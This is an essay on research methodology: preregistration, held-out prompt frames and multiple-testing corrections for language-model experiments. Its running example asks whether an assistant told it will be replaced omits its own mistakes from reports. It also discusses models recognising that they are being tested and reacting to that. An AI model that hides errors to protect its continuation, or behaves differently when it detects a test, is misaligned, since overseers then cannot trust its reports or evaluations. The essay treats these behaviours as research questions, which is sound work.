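|---|---|---|
| Public registration | The plan's content and date, which an independent body recorded | Whether the researchers had already run the experiment |
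| Embargoed registration | The same, once the embargo ends | Anything before then, including how many rival plans the team has filed |
| Hash in a repository | That the published plan is the file the researchers hashed; also its date, if an independent party recorded the hash at the time | The date, if the repository was private |
| Local file | The content that the researchers choose to show | The date, since the owner of a computer can change a file's date |

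*What Does a Harness Repair?* used two of these forms. The team froze the plans for its first three studies in a private repository and later published them with their hashes. As the paper acknowledges, readers can confirm that these are the frozen files but not when the team froze them. The team registered the fourth plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, so an independent body vouches for its date. That plan was under an embargo, which the team lifted early when it posted the paper. The team could have protected the other three plans in a similar way with almost no effort by publicly posting their hashes on the day it froze them. This would have shown that the plans existed by then without revealing their contents.

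The date a prediction was registered matters most when the prediction succeeds. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) reports a registered prediction that failed. In the study, groups of 32 language-model agents discuss whether a claim is true, and each agent reads only some of the others' messages. From 31,824 queries to single agents, Fukushima measured how strongly each message sways the model and calculated when a group could still settle on the wrong answer. Before running any group, he registered the prediction that groups could no longer do so once agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of their 31 possible sources.

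In 1,414 group discussions, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. Even when 75% of the agents began with the correct answer, that side won only 28–45% of the time. Because the prediction was so far off, few readers will suspect that it was backdated. And because the predicted figure was registered, the researchers could not claim that the theory had implied this outcome all along.

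Fukushima traced the failure to the wording of the claims. Each claim inclines the model towards one answer before the model reads any messages, and the claims in the experiment favoured the correct answer less than the average claim in the calibration had. Once the calculation used each claim's own inclination, the same message weights reproduced the results. Because this explanation came after the data, it needed a fresh test. On a second model, a calibration on eight claims predicted the outcome correctly in 15 of 16 conditions.

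### What a deviation costs

A locked plan needs a rule for handling departures from it, and that rule can have drastic effects. The fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* tested, among other things, whether a search on unbalanced examples produces prompts that neglect the rarer answer. The plan was for the team to hash the full text of every request and log the hashes before the first call of the evaluation. Instead, the program hashed each batch of requests just before sending it and saved the hashes on the rented machine, and nobody logged them in advance.

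The team disclosed this beforehand as a harmless change and did not record it as a deviation. After the results were in, Codex, an AI coding agent, pointed out in a review that under the plan any departure from a registered procedure was a deviation, and any deviation made every claim in the study "descriptive only". The team accepted the point and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but the five of the twelve claims that had met their criteria lost that status.

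Under a rule this strict, researchers cannot excuse a deviation because they like the result. Here, though, the penalty was too harsh, since the late hashes changed no request or score. The changes in the third study were more serious. During its searches, the team altered the conditions for stopping or restarting a search. They concede that the original code would have halted some of the searches, and that the effect on the selected prompts is unknown. Those results kept their confirmatory status because that study's rule allowed changes that did not affect the requests, parsing, scoring or order of calls.

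How much a deviation weakens a claim should depend on whether it could have changed the result. Under the plan for the replacement notice, therefore, nobody may alter the set of completed runs, while record-keeping mistakes are only logged. The plan can also permit foreseeable changes in advance. The harness team's fourth plan allowed one change of graphics card before the evaluation began, and the team used it when the rental company had no card free. The office researchers could likewise state what they will do if the provider withdraws the model halfway through.

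### What a registered plan can fail to cover

A timestamp shows that a plan existed by a certain date, but not whether the researchers already knew the answer. In her template, Vaccaro asks them to confirm that data collection has not begun. She grants that researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

Researchers can lie about preregistration more easily when they study language models than when they study people. A researcher who has secretly run the experiment can register it and run it again, and the new logs will carry genuine later dates. At temperature zero, even the text may be the same. In one check in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, two models each repeated 800 replies exactly. At higher temperatures the replies differ, but with 2,000 runs the rates will be close to the earlier ones. Researchers can rule this out completely only by testing a model that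 did not exist when they registered the plan.

An honest registration may also fail to cover the claim the paper makes. *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) reported that four laboratories had found new effects using careful methods, including preregistration, and that the effects replicated at a high rate. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. The laboratories had preregistered individual studies but not the measures and analyses behind the headline claim about replicability, although the paper said they had. The editors also objected that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but disputed the other criticisms.

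The same mismatch could easily arise with the replacement notice. The plan covers one notice, one model and one office setting. It would not support a paper title claiming that language models hide their mistakes when they face replacement, even if the researchers followed every line. A simple precaution is to write into the plan, for each possible result, the sentence that result would justify. For a side comparison between two versions of a model, the second plan in *What Does a Harness Repair?* fixed both the wording of the conclusion and a limit on its interpretation.

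### Whether registration improves research

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Registered Reports, a stricter practice than registration alone, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the paper before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

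Much of that gap may come from the journals' commitment, which removes the incentive to hide null results. Many of the Registered Reports were also replications, and researchers may prefer to replicate effects they doubt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a team gains by filing a plan that no reviewer reads.

Studies of ordinary preregistration disagree about its effects. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in Practice*, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often justified them with a power calculation, but they did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. Vaccaro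 cites both papers as early evidence that registration works, which overstates the support from *Preregistration in Practice*. Both papers compare studies whose researchers chose whether to register, so the groups may differ in other ways, and neither paper concerns language models. The argument for locking an experiment on a model rests mainly on the arithmetic of selection and on cases like Pita's, where a separate test changed the conclusion.

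Szollosi, Kellen, Navarro and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* They argue that researchers can learn about a theory from a statistical test only to the extent that the tested prediction follows from the theory. Registering the prediction does not strengthen that link or give any reason to expect better theories.

The replacement notice is vulnerable to this criticism. The model might omit the error because it is concerned about its own continuation. It might also treat the report as a handover and shorten it, or an alarming message might distract it from the delivery date. All three explanations predict more omissions, so even a flawlessly registered increase of 10 points would not distinguish between them. Fukushima's theory, by contrast, predicted a particular number, and when that number proved wrong, the error pointed to a specific faulty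 assumption.

The objection shows that registration is insufficient, but not that it is useless. A vague hypothesis does more harm when the researchers can also choose among twenty notices after seeing the results. They can also make the hypothesis less vague by stating where it should hold. If concern about continuation causes the omissions, the notice should have a similar effect on a model that assigns nurses to shifts, so a result from the hospital frame could contradict the theory.

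## Choosing the frames and prompts to hold out

A result from the hospital frame can contradict a theory about the office only if both frames test the same thing. Each frame therefore keeps the same manipulation and outcome measure but changes the model's role, the setting, the vocabulary, the stakes, the length of the prompt and the format of the reply. In the running example, every frame includes the announcement of a replacement, and the outcome is the number of reports that leave out the model's own mistake.

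Each secondary frame needs a newly written version of the notice. If researchers paste the winning notice from their pilot into all five secondary frames, its unusually strong wording may raise the results there too. If the tuned wording's hypothetical 9-point advantage carried over in full, the pasted notice would average 13 points in the new frames, while newly written notices would average 4. A team with money for more runs can also test the old notice in the secondary frames, to learn whether a drop comes from the new wording or the new frame.

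A new frame can easily change more than the surface of an experiment by accident. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran classic psychology experiments on language models, both in their textbook form and with invented content. In the anchoring experiment, the anchor had no effect on the typical estimate of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B when the questions were about general knowledge. When they were about quantities of invented goods, the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this may be perfectly rational, since the prompt contained no other information about the quantity. The model had no knowledge of the invented goods, so the experiment no longer tested whether an anchor can override what a model knows.

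The role a prompt assigns can also hide the effect of the manipulation. In Bose's reciprocity experiment, another agent did or did not do the model a favour before making a burdensome request. The model always complied when the prompt described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never did when the prompt described it as sceptical and independent-minded. The favour made no difference in either case. A secondary frame that casts the assistant as a scrupulous compliance officer might likewise produce no omissions under either notice.

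### How far a new frame is from the old one

A success means more when the new frame is further from the office. The table sorts the running example into three distances.

| Distance from the office | Example | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same week of correspondence with a newly written notice | The effect does not depend on one text |
| New scenario of the same kind | Travel desk, school timetable: clerical work and a mistake that causes inconvenience | The effect extends to other clerical assistants |
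| Different domain | Hospital rota, software maintenance, warehouse: other vocabulary, records or stakes | The effect extends to assistants in quite different workplaces |

Failures become harder to interpret as the held-out frames get further from the original. If a fresh paraphrase removes the effect, the effect probably depended on the original wording. If the effect disappears in the hospital frame, the notice may have been less believable there, or an unstaffed night shift may be too serious for the model ever to leave out of its report. Results from nearer frames help to narrow down the cause. Even five successes would leave much untested, because all the frames involve an employer and a written report. They don't cover, for example, a model that makes a mistake while teaching a child at home.

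How much a new frame differs from the original ones also determines what kind of memory it can rule out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of exam questions that leaked into training data, distinguishes word-for-word memory from a more diffuse kind. Paraphrasing controls for the first, but detecting the second requires material that is new rather than reworded.

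Bose's version of Asch's conformity experiment shows that changing the test material can greatly change the result. In the original, people judge the length of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment and included an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B followed the wrong majority in 46.2% of trials with lines, but in only 3.8% of trials with strings of symbols. For gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. The symbols were harder for the Llama models even without a majority, so the comparison between models is confounded. Still, testing Llama only on reworded line problems could easily have missed the large drop.

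### Why one author's materials are not enough

Psychologists have known a version of this problem since Herbert H. Clark published *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* in 1973. A typical experiment might compare how fast a few dozen people read two types of word, using a few dozen words. The usual statistics treated the people as a sample from a population, but treated the words as if there were no others, so a significant result supported a claim about new people but not about new words. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* reports simulations in which tests that allowed for the sampling of only people or only words could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

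Frames pose the same problem as Clark's words. The example runs both notices in every frame, which cancels out differences between frames in the base rate of omissions, but not differences in how strongly the notice works. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that a replication use a new but comparable set of stimuli (the materials that participants respond to), and often a larger one.

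Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, measured how much the choice of materials can affect a study's results. They recruited 15 research teams to design studies of the same five questions, such as whether negotiators who open with an extreme offer lose the other side's trust. The organisers stated each question without a predicted direction and withheld the original methods and results from the designers, though four teams included people who had worked on one of the original studies. There were 64 designs, including the original materials, and the organisers randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to them.

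For four of the five questions, some designs produced a significant effect in one direction and others produced one in the opposite direction. Chance accounted for between 1% and 24% of the variation in effect sizes, depending on the question. When the organisers repeated everything with new participants, results again varied widely between designs. Some effects still appeared in both rounds. For example, extreme offers reduced trust by an average of 1.04 standard deviations in the first round and 0.60 in the second.

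A team whose materials produced a large effect on one question was no more likely to do so on another, so the remedy is to use several authors rather than look for a better one. The project may have understated the variation, since the teams came from the organisers' networks and all wrote short online questionnaires. Its participants were people, though, and nobody has run an equivalent project on language models.

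### Drawing frames by a rule

The researchers invented the five secondary frames in the example, and these may resemble the office more than a typical workplace does. To draw a sample instead, they would first have to define a population, such as all jobs in which an AI assistant does routine work for an organisation, can make a mistake that leaves a record, and reports to a person. They might take 60 such jobs from an official list of occupations, group them by stakes and type of record, and use a random number generator with a recorded seed to pick one or two from each group. If the manipulation doesn't fit a job, they would replace that job with the next one drawn and record the reason.

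*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* proposes a procedure of this type for psychology, called Mix-and-Match, because researchers usually choose their stimuli unsystematically and don't document the choice. Simonsohn (2025), a co-author of that paper, argues in *Stimulus Plots* that stimuli should serve internal validity rather than the traditional aim of external validity. Internal validity is confidence that the manipulation itself caused the difference, while external validity means that the effect of the tested stimuli resembles that of untested ones.

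Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, likewise warn that a narrow choice of stimuli threatens construct validity as well as external validity. Construct validity is whether a manipulation varies what it is meant to vary. A single notice announcing a replacement might also sound alarming, and the alarm could then explain any effect. That explanation becomes less plausible if five people write five notices that have only the replacement in common.

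Both reasons favour varied frames and a documented rule, but they support different claims. Frames chosen for variety can rule out rival explanations even if their average effect does not estimate the effect for any wider set of frames. A random draw supports an estimate, but only for the 60 jobs on the list, which the researchers also chose.

The people who write the frames should not know the pilot results. If the prompts enter the locked record before the main experiment runs, the writers cannot know the primary result either. Following Landy and colleagues, the researchers would give the writers a neutral question ("does news of its replacement change what an assistant reports?") and a brief that lists what every frame must contain and sets a range for the frame's length and the position of the notice. The writers do not need to see the office prompt, and their frames will be less like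 it if they don't.

### Checking a frame without opening it

Before locking, someone has to check that each frame delivers the manipulation. Any reply from a model opens the frame, so this check can't use the quick method of sending the prompt to a model and asking what it understood.

Researchers can do much of the check from the text alone. Wang and Zhang included a table of each possible vote and majority, and concluded that a voter's survival is the same under both wordings. The table omits an exact tie, whose outcome the second wording leaves open, and doesn't show that only the first wording specifies that every living human must choose. A reader comparing the prompts side by side could have caught both differences. For the replacement notice, the researchers can list the facts that both conditions must state and have a program display every difference between the two texts.

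People who know neither the hypothesis nor the pilot results can then read one prompt each and say who made the mistake, what will happen on Monday, and whether the manager would expect to read about the mistake in the report. If several readers of the hospital prompt overlook the notice, the writer revises the prompt.

In Landy and colleagues' project, outside scientists rated how informative each design was from its materials alone. Higher-rated designs tended to give larger effects in the predicted direction (a correlation of 0.31), although leaving out the 18 lowest-rated ones barely changed the overall conclusions. The scientists' forecasts of the results, collected in the same survey, were better than chance. Readers who can guess which frames will work could filter out the others before any model has replied, so they should be asked whether the notice is clear but not whether it will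 have an effect.

The software also needs checking. In one of Landy and colleagues' designs, a coding error kept participants from seeing one of the two conditions, and the organisers had to collect new data about two months later. To catch such errors, a program can assemble every request in advance and compare it with the locked text. The scoring needs a check too. Bose's program at first classified refusals as unreadable replies because the model used curly apostrophes and the program looked for straight ones. To test the judge in the hospital frame, the researchers can write a dozen reports by hand, including some that admit the error, some that omit it, some that hint at it and some that refuse the task. This tests the scoring without revealing anything about how the model behaves.

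Nobody can tell from reading a frame whether the model would ever leave out an empty night shift. The researchers can get some idea of such problems by giving up a few held-out frames for testing. Suppose their rule produces seven frames. They draw two at random, open them, and find that the model always lists every event of the week, so the notice can't affect what it includes. They then change the brief to ask for a shorter report, and the writers revise the other five frames to match. The two opened frames are now development frames, and the other five remain held out.

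### Shared authors and published scenarios

A held-out frame can be compromised even if nobody has opened it. When one person writes all the frames, the frames may share unintended features, such as a stern manager or a notice that always comes just before the request for a report. An effect that depends on one of these features may then appear to generalise because the held-out frames have it too.

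The same can happen when one language model writes them all. Writing more scenarios doesn't prevent this, since even a thousand can all involve the same decision, as those of Migliarini and colleagues did. If researchers use models to draft frames, they should use several, preferably excluding the one they will test, and give the drafts to different people to edit.

Another risk is that the model may have been trained on published scenarios, which a web search cannot rule out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that, on science and technology questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, behavioural tests indicated about 38 percentage points more memorisation than a web search did.

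Behavioural tests can also wrongly suggest that a model remembers a text. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to pick the original text of a description from four versions. It favoured the original for 47.2% of published descriptions and for 47.2% of descriptions that had never been published, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Its above-chance score on the published descriptions was therefore not evidence that it remembered them. Researchers who want to run such a test on their frames need unpublished texts for comparison. They also have to wait until they have the results from those frames, because the test shows the text to the model.

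Writing new scenarios and keeping them offline is simpler. If a public registration includes the full prompts, they could end up in the training data of later models. Teams that plan to test those models can publish a hash of the prompts instead.

### When the model recognises the experiment

A model may recognise a familiar type of experiment in a story it has never seen. Bose's study at least partly separates the story from the recognition. Half the prompts named the experiment, and the other half presented the same task as routine work. Bose used both kinds of prompt with each story, which in the gain-loss experiment was either the textbook disease outbreak or an invented logistics failure.

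The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona. The effect is the share of safe choices under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording. Each share is based on about 160 replies.

| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook outbreak | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Invented logistics failure | 0.019 | 0.787 |

Without the name, the model almost always chose the safe option under both wordings. With it, the model chose the safe option in the outbreak scenario 99.4% of the time under the gain wording and 37.5% under the loss wording. A model reciting the textbook result should have shown the larger effect in the textbook scenario, so Bose rules out simple recall. The model may instead have learned that framing experiments are supposed to produce such a gap. It may also behave differently because the name makes the task look like a test, or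 it may treat the name as an instruction. A deliberately wrong name would help separate these explanations, but Bose has not yet tried one.

The difference between 0.619 and 0.787 is too large to be sampling noise, but there was only one scenario of each kind, so it may reflect this particular logistics story rather than invented content in general. The effect without the name is also not near zero in every model. Chandramouli and Gernand found substantial gaps in all six of their models, which were given only the scenario. Some of those models may have recognised the famous outbreak without the name, although the outbreak alone did not produce the effect in gpt-oss-120B.

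Held-out frames protect against peculiarities of one frame, but not against a cue that all the frames share. Suppose a team had named the experiment in all its prompts, developed them on the outbreak frame and held out the logistics failure. The effect would have passed the test with a higher score than before, even though it depended entirely on the name.

In the running example, that cue could be the plot itself, in which an assistant learns that it will be replaced while it has a mistake to hide. A model trained on descriptions of safety tests might recognise this plot in a hospital as easily as in an office. The frames should therefore differ in how conspicuous the plot is. In some, the replacement notice can be one of a dozen routine announcements, and several other people can also make mistakes that week. If the effect appears only where the plot is obvious, the model may be responding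 to the recognition that it is being tested rather than to the prospect of replacement.

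## Opening the secondary frames once and in order

Varied frames protect against retuning only if the researchers leave them alone until the office result is on record. The procedure has six steps.

| Step | Error it blocks | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop the notice and the scoring on development frames | Tuning on the frames that will later be the test | Someone tries the hospital prompt to see whether it works |
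| 2. Lock the plan, with the secondary prompts and tests in it | Picking easier frames or tests after a result | The plan names the frames but leaves their tests open |
| 3. Run the primary frame | Promoting whichever frame gives the largest effect | The team runs all six frames together and then decides which one is primary |
| 4. Record the verdict | Reading a weak office result in the light of the others | The team postpones the verdict until the hospital results arrive |
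| 5. Open every secondary frame once | Repairing or rerunning a frame until it succeeds | A disappointing frame gets a "technical" rerun |
| 6. Report every frame | Showing only the successes | A failed frame disappears as unsuitable |

Researchers can easily skip the fourth step, because they usually know the verdict as soon as they see the numbers. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), which tests whether a set of instructions makes five models write safer code, has a simple way to enforce the step. Before reading the results in any other way, its author answered registered questions in writing, such as whether the instructions had made any model's code significantly worse. For the replacement notice, the record would be one sentence with the office effect and its interval, posted before anyone sends the first hospital request.

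The fifth step works best as a single batch. If the researchers look at the hospital result before they run the school frame, they may find a reason to adjust the school prompt. They also need to know that the model has not changed since the office experiment. Under the plan for the fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the work would have stopped if the hardware had changed after the first replication call. Users of a hosted model cannot see such changes, but they can run a few hundred more office prompts alongside the secondary frames and check that the omission rates have stayed the same.

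No study of language models seems to have locked one frame and then opened others. *Gubernaut* (2026), which tests a program for regulating simulated emotions in AI agents, did something similar with models. Its team locked the plan for the main stage on 10 June 2026, before generating any transcripts, and unblinded the results the next day. On 20 June it registered an extension that added Grok 4.3 as a fourth model and a fourth judge. The extension reused the earlier transcripts unchanged, so it could add results but not change existing ones. The team offers this as an answer to the suspicion that it kept adding models until enough passed. The answer is only partial, because the team registered the extension after seeing the first results, whereas secondary frames are in the plan from the start.

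### Evidence that nobody ran a frame early

A call log records the time, text and outcome of every request. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026), a study of misreporting by models that interpret images, reports log totals of 5,490 attempts and 5,490 completed trials for its held-out scenes, with no failures or retries. The logged calls therefore include no second attempt made to replace an unwelcome reply. But the log covers only calls made through the study's own program. The three models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, where no provider would have a second record of the calls.

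In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, Panossian (2026) retrieved the provider's copy of the input for each of his 320 requests and compared it byte for byte with what he had sent. He concedes that he cannot prove how many times the provider ran a request.

A log should also cover experiments that failed or were never run. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists its protocols with their dates, hashes and outcomes, including null results and one experiment not yet run. Two entries refer to a note file instead of giving a hash, so a reader cannot check them from the list alone.

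The office researchers can make early runs easier to detect by counting calls to the tested model. Their pilot used twenty notices with 100 runs in each of two conditions, which is 4,000 calls, and the main experiment needs another 4,000. The provider's usage statement should therefore show 8,000 calls when they record the verdict, and they would have to explain any extra calls. This check would miss calls made from a second account, so it can't prove that there were no early runs.

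A stronger safeguard is to keep the secondary frames from the research team until the verdict is public. The people who wrote the frames can hold the text and put only a hash of it in the locked plan. The researchers could still write and test their own hospital prompt, but they could not tune the notice to the actual hospital frame. An outside custodian also provides an independent date, whereas Fukushima, for example, acknowledges that his local timestamps and hashes do not provide one.

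### Two rules for a failed primary test

Under a *gated* rule, researchers open the secondary frames only if the primary test passes, so the frames stay closed if the office experiment fails. Under an *ungated* rule, researchers open them either way, but the secondary results cannot make a failed primary test count as a pass.

Drug trials have long used a version of the gate. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a company can formally test a trial's secondary outcomes when it has shown an effect on the primary one. The same patients usually supply both kinds of outcome, so the data exist either way and the gate restricts what the company may claim. With held-out frames, the gate can also prevent the data from being collected, which leaves the frames unused for a later experiment.

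Gating keeps false positives rare because researchers fix the order of the tests in advance and stop at the first failure. Without gating, six independent tests of nonexistent effects, each at the 5% level, would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. With gating, and each test still run at 5%, a false positive can occur only if the first test of a nonexistent effect passes, because the researchers stop if it fails. That test passes at most 5% of the time, so the chance of any false positive in the whole sequence is also at most 5%. This holds for any number of tests, whether or not they are independent.

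The five secondary frames have no natural order, so the researchers need another way to divide the 5% among them. The simplest is the Bonferroni method, which tests each frame at 1%. Holm (1979) improved on it in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the smallest with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, and so on up to 5%/1. Testing stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

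The thresholds can rise while the chance of making any false claim stays at or below 5%. Suppose that m of the five effects do not exist. The chance that any of their p-values is 5%/m or lower is at most m × 5%/m = 5%. Otherwise, all m p-values are above 5%/m. If Holm's procedure reaches the smallest of them, it has passed at most 5 − m others, so the threshold is 5%/m or lower and the procedure stops without making a false claim. Holm's procedure supports every claim that Bonferroni supports and sometimes more. In an example with ten tests, Holm calculated that the chance of detecting both of two moderate effects rises from 43.9% to 56.5%.

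The gate and Holm's procedure together also keep the overall rate of false claims at 5%. If the notice has no effect in the office, any false claim requires a false positive there first. If it does have an effect in the office, false claims can come only from the secondary frames, where Holm's procedure limits their rate to 5%.

### Both rules on the replacement notice

The table gives invented results for the secondary frames, with 2,000 runs per condition and a standard error of 1.58 points. The assumed shared effect is larger than the 4 points in the earlier example. Each p-value is for a test of whether the effect differs from 5 points, the smallest effect of interest. If the p-value is below 5% and the estimated effect is above 5 points, the whole 95% interval lies above 5 points.

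| Frame | Effect in points | p-value | Holm's threshold | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel desk | 11.0 | 0.01% | 1% | Yes |
| School timetable | 9.5 | 0.4% | 1.25% | Yes |
| Warehouse | 9.0 | 1.1% | 1.67% | Yes |
| Software maintenance | 8.4 | 3.1% | 2.5% | No |
| Hospital rota | 3.0 | 21% | Not reached | No |

Bonferroni would have rejected the warehouse as well. The software frame would have passed if it had been the only test.

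The researchers could instead have fixed an order for these frames too. If they had worked from the travel desk down to the hospital, testing each frame at the 5% level, they would have confirmed four effects and stopped at the fifth. If they had started with the hospital, they would have confirmed none. The FDA warns that important hypotheses far down such a list may never be tested. A fixed order is therefore a better choice than Holm's procedure only when researchers have a good reason to expect the effect to fade with distance from the office.

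A claim that the notice works in all five frames needs no correction for multiple testing, because all five tests must succeed, but that also makes it much harder to establish. If the chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points is 88% in one frame, the chance of detecting it in all five is 53%, assuming the frames are independent. The FDA does not allow companies to make up for this loss by loosening the individual tests.

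Whether the gate matters depends on the office result.

| Office result | Gated rule | Ungated rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points, interval 8.9 to 15.1: supported | All five frames open; three effects confirmed | The same |
| 7 points, interval 3.9 to 10.1: inconclusive | All five frames stay closed | All five frames open; the verdict stays inconclusive and the five effects are exploratory |

In the second case, a team using the ungated rule would see effects of 9 to 11 points in three frames and would be tempted to claim that the notice works after all. If the plan allowed such claims, the study would have two chances of a false positive, and the overall error rate could reach 10%, whereas the ban keeps it at 5%. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of how a prompt's language affects a model's efficiency, has a similar ban.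 It describes one robustness analysis as "never pooled with, or used to rescue" the result it accompanies.

The gate would save the team 20,000 calls, but calls are cheap, and keeping five frames unopened is more valuable. If the researchers intend to redesign the notice after a failure, they will need those frames to test the new version. If the study ends with this experiment, they lose little by opening the frames, and they may learn that the office result was an exception. Either way, they have to state the rule in the plan. Otherwise they can open the frames after a near miss and leave them closed after a clear failure.

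### A failed study with one tempting result

Panossian committed to an ungated rule that later prevented him from using one of his results. He asked whether the layout of a prompt changes the programs that models write from it. Each prompt described a psychological theory, either in connected sentences or as labelled instructions specifying what to hold fixed, what to change and how the output should respond. Two versions of GPT turned five theories into 320 small sets of equations. Panossian then changed the inputs to the equations and measured whether the two models' programs for the same theory behaved more alike under the labelled layout.

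His first hypothesis was about changing one input, and his second was about changing two at once. He ran the tests for the second only after he had analysed and sealed the results for the first and verified an independent timestamp. This resembles opening a secondary frame after recording the primary verdict, but both sets of tests used the same 320 programs, so the second involved no new model output.

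The plan required 27 criteria to hold on two scales for both hypotheses, or 108 checks in all. Only 19 passed, and the verdict on each hypothesis was "not supported". The exception was a measure of how much closer the two models' programs became, for which the plan required at least 0.15. With two inputs changed, it was 0.517 on one scale (p = 0.00125) and 0.069 on the other. With one input changed, it was close to zero on both scales.

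Panossian reports the 0.517 as one result within a failed study. A researcher with no plan could have written a paper about it, since its p-value survived a correction for all 20 tests in the study in one of his registered secondary analyses. Under his plan, however, the secondary analyses could not change the verdict "in either direction", and none could serve as a consolation if the main test failed.

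The secondary analyses were still useful. In one, between 68% and 96% of the measured responses were exactly zero, depending on the output. Most of the programs therefore did not react to most of the changes, which may be why the layout appeared to matter so little. Panossian also ran no positive control, a case with a known effect that the set-up should detect. Requiring all 108 checks to pass protects well against a false success, but it means the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

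He departed from his plan once, when three test runs for the second hypothesis timed out and he repeated them despite a registered limit of one attempt. His software marked that stage invalid, but he treats it as valid because the fault occurred before the program had read any of the data for those runs. His reasoning is convincing, and the verdict went against him anyway, but he still recommends that future plans include a rule for such retries. The office plan has such a rule for single calls but needs one for whole frames too. Otherwise, a rerun of the hospital frame for technical reasons will look suspicious even when it is legitimate.

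### After a secondary frame fails

In the invented results, the notice raised omissions by only 3 points in the hospital. Suppose the researchers decide that an unstaffed night shift is too serious for any model to leave out, replace it with a swapped lunch break, and see the effect rise to 9 points. They have found a plausible hypothesis, that the notice affects the reporting of minor mistakes, but they have not confirmed it. They chose the lunch break because the night shift had failed, so the hospital is now a development frame.

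The other four frames have also become development frames, since the researchers knew all five results when they changed the design. To test the new hypothesis, they need a new locked plan and a new closed set, with minor and serious mistakes in several workplaces. The original 3 points stay in the report. In draft guidance quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, the FDA applied the same reasoning to later analyses of failed drug trials, because a desire for success can influence the choice of analysis.

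If a software fault left the notice out of the hospital requests, the model never received the treatment, and rerunning the experiment with the locked text corrects the error without changing the design. The researchers should publish both runs and show the fault in the requests rather than infer it from the low effect.

New closed sets are easier to get if the writers prepare them at the start. They could write fifteen frames and divide them at random into three sets, one for each version of the design. The team would then open each set only once, as Sion (2026) did with the sealed test set in *Before the Choice*. The team would still need to report earlier rounds, even with fresh frames. If the notice has no effect and a team repeats the whole procedure ten times, with a 5% error rate each time, it has a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

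### Why a few frames cannot be reused

Since new frames take work, researchers may want to test the revised notice on the old ones. This carries a danger familiar from machine learning, where people often reuse a holdout set, the data kept aside for testing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data in *The reusable holdout* (2015). They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 attributes and a label unrelated to them, so no method could predict the label correctly more than 50% of the time.

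A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, and kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout data. The analyst then combined 500 of them into one prediction rule and tested it on the same holdout data, where it appeared to be right more than 63% of the time. The analyst had learned a little about the accidental patterns in the holdout data from each check, and the final rule combined them. Researchers would make the same mistake if they revised the notice, tested it on the five old frames and kept whichever version did better, because they would be fitting the notice to those frames as they once fitted it to the office.

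Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that the analyst uses to query the holdout set instead of accessing it directly. For each query, it compares the average in the training data with the average in the holdout data.

1. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, the program returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the holdout average is close to it.
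2. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The threshold is also noisy, so the analyst cannot find the holdout average by trial and error. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false success. *The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions n cases can support under different conditions. The number can grow exponentially with n if earlier answers never influence later questions. Otherwise, it grows only in proportion to n under naive reuse, and with n² under Dwork and colleagues' method.

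For the secondary frames, n is five. More runs in each frame reduce the sampling noise but do not increase n. Thresholdout has to add enough noise to hide the contribution of any single case. One case out of 10,000 can move an average rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, whereas one frame out of five can move it by up to 20. Noise large enough to hide a frame would also hide the effects the researchers are looking for. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues prove how many cases are enough. Their formula gives about 670,000 cases for one question with a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence. The formula is very cautious, as the experiment with 10,000 cases shows, but no refinement is likely to bring the number down to five.

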